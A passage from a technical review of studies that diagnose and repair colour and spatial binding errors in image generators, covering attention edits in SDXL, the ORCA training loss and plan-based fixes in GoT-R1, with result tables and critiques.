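| Remove the attribute word | −0.0011 | −0.0002 | −0.0029 | −0.0031 |
| Give all words equal weight | +0.0054 | −0.1338 | +0.0577 | +0.0207 |

Strengthening the word "blue" had its largest average effect in the enlarging half of both models. In SDXL, that stage includes the block that Surkov and colleagues associated with colour and texture. But the gains were less than one pixel in a hundred, and neither was statistically significant after correction for testing several stages. The only entry in the table that remains significant is the fall of 0.1338, which shows that SDXL needs the prompt's words at that stage to get colours right, but not that emphasising them there repairs anything.

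The sample may have been too small. Wu and Summa estimate that, before that correction, 52 prompts gave a 69% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size in SDXL and a 56% chance in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A direct comparison of the two stages favoured the enlarging stage in SDXL (p = 0.003), but the difference in Stable Diffusion 1.5 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

Wu and Summa found stronger evidence against the SDXL edit when they repeated it on 220 new prompts and used separate software to outline the objects. The gain over the unedited images was no longer distinguishable from zero. On a finer measure of colour, the background moved towards the requested colour about as much as the object did (0.157 and 0.155). The edit seems to tint the whole picture, so for "a blue pizza on a table" it would make both the pizza and the table slightly bluer.

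Wu and Summa also argue that the best place to detect the fault isn't the best place to correct it. To measure detection, they compare how much of the attribute word's attention falls on the object in common and rare prompts. In both models, the deepest shrinking stage had the largest difference, but only if negative differences are ignored. In SDXL, the difference was +0.0039 there, but it was larger and in the opposite direction (−0.0118) in the enlarging stage, where strengthening worked best. In the shrinking stage, rare prompts with more attention on the object also tended to have slightly worse colours. The study supports measuring detection and repair separately, as does the work on feature steering, but it doesn't yet reliably show where to intervene.

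Attend-and-Excite and similar methods correct attention in all layers at once. Wu and Summa predict that correcting only the enlarging half of the network would work at least as well. They didn't test this, but a test would be more informative than their own edits if the original methods have larger effects than those edits.

### Changing what training rewards

In *ORCA*, Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues (2026) attribute binding errors to training. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX still make these errors even though they have a second text encoder, T5, which preserves sentence structure better than CLIP. They conclude that the information about sentence structure reaches the denoiser, but the usual training objective doesn't directly reward linking it to the image's layout.

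Their method adds such a reward. It first estimates what T5 contributes beyond CLIP, by translating T5's vector for the prompt into CLIP's space with a learned matrix $W$ and subtracting CLIP's vector:

$$\Delta = W z_{\text{T5}} - z_{\text{CLIP}}$$

A small network turns $\Delta$ into 64 directions, the columns of a matrix $K(\Delta)$. The method reads the denoiser's activation $h$ along those directions and compares the result with 64 numbers $z(x)$ that describe the real training picture. These numbers come from DINOv2, a separate vision model that learned from images without labels. The full loss is

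$$L = L_{\text{diff}} + \lambda\,\|z(x) - K(\Delta)^\top h\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{diff}}$ is the usual denoising loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. The prompt therefore determines which aspects of the activation have to match the picture. After training, the developers discard the extra parts, so generation costs nothing more.

Hemmat and colleagues trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on captioned photographs. The table shows GenEval scores in per cent for a model with 458 million parameters after 150,000 training steps. REPA is an earlier method that also matches activations to a vision model, but without using the prompt.

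| Training | Single object | Colour of one object | Two objects | Colour attribution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6 | 43.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 19.1 |
| REPA | 63.8 | 62.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 24.9 |
| ORCA | 63.4 | 63.8 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 27.2 |

ORCA's gains concentrate on binding in relative terms, as Hemmat and colleagues say, but colour attribution tripled from a score near zero. In percentage points, that score rose by 4.5, while the score for the colour of a single object rose by 20.7, so much of the benefit looks like faster learning in general. The comparison with REPA supports their case better. The two methods are about equal on single objects, and ORCA is ahead on two objects and colour attribution, although each figure comes from one training run.

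After 200,000 training steps, ORCA reached 29.1% overall and 9.0% on colour attribution, while ordinary training for twice as long reached 24.7% and 3.5%. Both models still got more than nine in ten colour attribution images wrong. *ComfySearch* (2026) lists an overall score of 74% for the medium version of Stable Diffusion 3. The models tested with ORCA are too weak to show whether the extra loss would help one that already gets most colours right.

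The controls varied the input to the network that chooses the 64 directions. With $\Delta$, the FID was 17.3 (lower is better). It rose to 19.4 with T5's vector alone, 20.0 with CLIP's alone, and 19.5 with a fixed random input. These increases are larger than the 0.56 gap between two ORCA runs with the same settings, so using the difference between the encoders seems to help. Hemmat and colleagues also credit the binding gains to $\Delta$, but FID measures general image quality. To support that claim, they would need to report GenEval scores for the same controls.

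ORCA is a repair to build into future models. Hemmat and colleagues haven't used it to fine-tune a finished model such as FLUX, so it isn't yet available to someone whose current model makes a pizza red by mistake.

### A generator that writes a plan first

The cause of a wrong combination is much easier to find when the model outputs an intermediate step. GoT-R1 first generates a written plan that lists each object with its attributes and box coordinates, then generates the image. It builds on Janus-Pro and produces the image as a sequence of 576 tokens rather than by diffusion, so results about its parts don't carry over directly to Stable Diffusion.

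Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, compared the plans with both the prompts and the images. On 300 prompts about spatial relations, 94% of the generated layouts followed the relation in the plan. But of the 192 plans that Gonuguntla could check against the prompt, about one in five had the relation wrong. The errors depended heavily on wording. Plans were right 98% of the time for "on the left of" and about 54% for "on the right of", even when the two phrasings described the same layout.

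From those figures, the plan seemed to be the weak part, and Gonuguntla confirmed this by changing the plans and regenerating the images from the same seed.

| Change to the plan | Images with the correct relation (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0 |
| Swap the two boxes in every plan | 47.7 |
| Correct the plans that fail a check | 81.0 |
| Keep the text and move the boxes to fit the prompt | 85.7 |
| Substitute a correct plan with well-separated boxes | 88.3 |

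Moving the boxes helped mainly on the 39 prompts where the plan had been wrong, raising accuracy on them by 64 percentage points. The results ranked in the same order in each of three runs with different seeds. Gonuguntla's study comes closer to complete debugging than the two diffusion studies do, because Gonuguntla detected the fault, traced it to a component, corrected that component and checked the outcome. In the 7-billion-parameter version of GoT-R1, however, more of the plans were already right, and only full substitution still brought a significant gain.

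The results depended on which model judged the images. When Gonuguntla swapped the boxes, BLIP's score for correct relations rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although the layouts had visibly flipped. An object detector agreed with the majority of five human raters on 81% of images, compared with 57% for BLIP. Reliance on BLIP, along with faulty plan templates, had led Gonuguntla to conclude in an earlier version of the project that substituted plans made the images worse.

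Colours also followed the plan. Swapping two colours in the plan but not in the prompt lowered the colour match from 0.79 to 0.56, with the objects still present. If the prompt asks for a blue pizza and the image shows a red one, reading the plan could therefore help locate the error. The error came from the planner if the plan lists a "red pizza", and from the image generator if it lists a "blue pizza". Gonuguntla's automatic check is too crude to make this distinction because it only checks that the requested colours appear somewhere in the plan, so a plan for a red pizza on a blue table would pass.

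GoT-R1 may follow its plans so closely because its training rewarded images that matched them, and a diffusion model without such training might not. Users can still try something similar by making the prompt more explicit. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite their hardest prompts for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5, the share of fully correct images rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. It rose from 23.0% to 33.0% on prompts that contradict common sense, but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial reasoning. If a more detailed prompt reliably produces a blue pizza, the image generator can evidently draw one, and the search for the cause can move to how the system interprets the shorter prompt.
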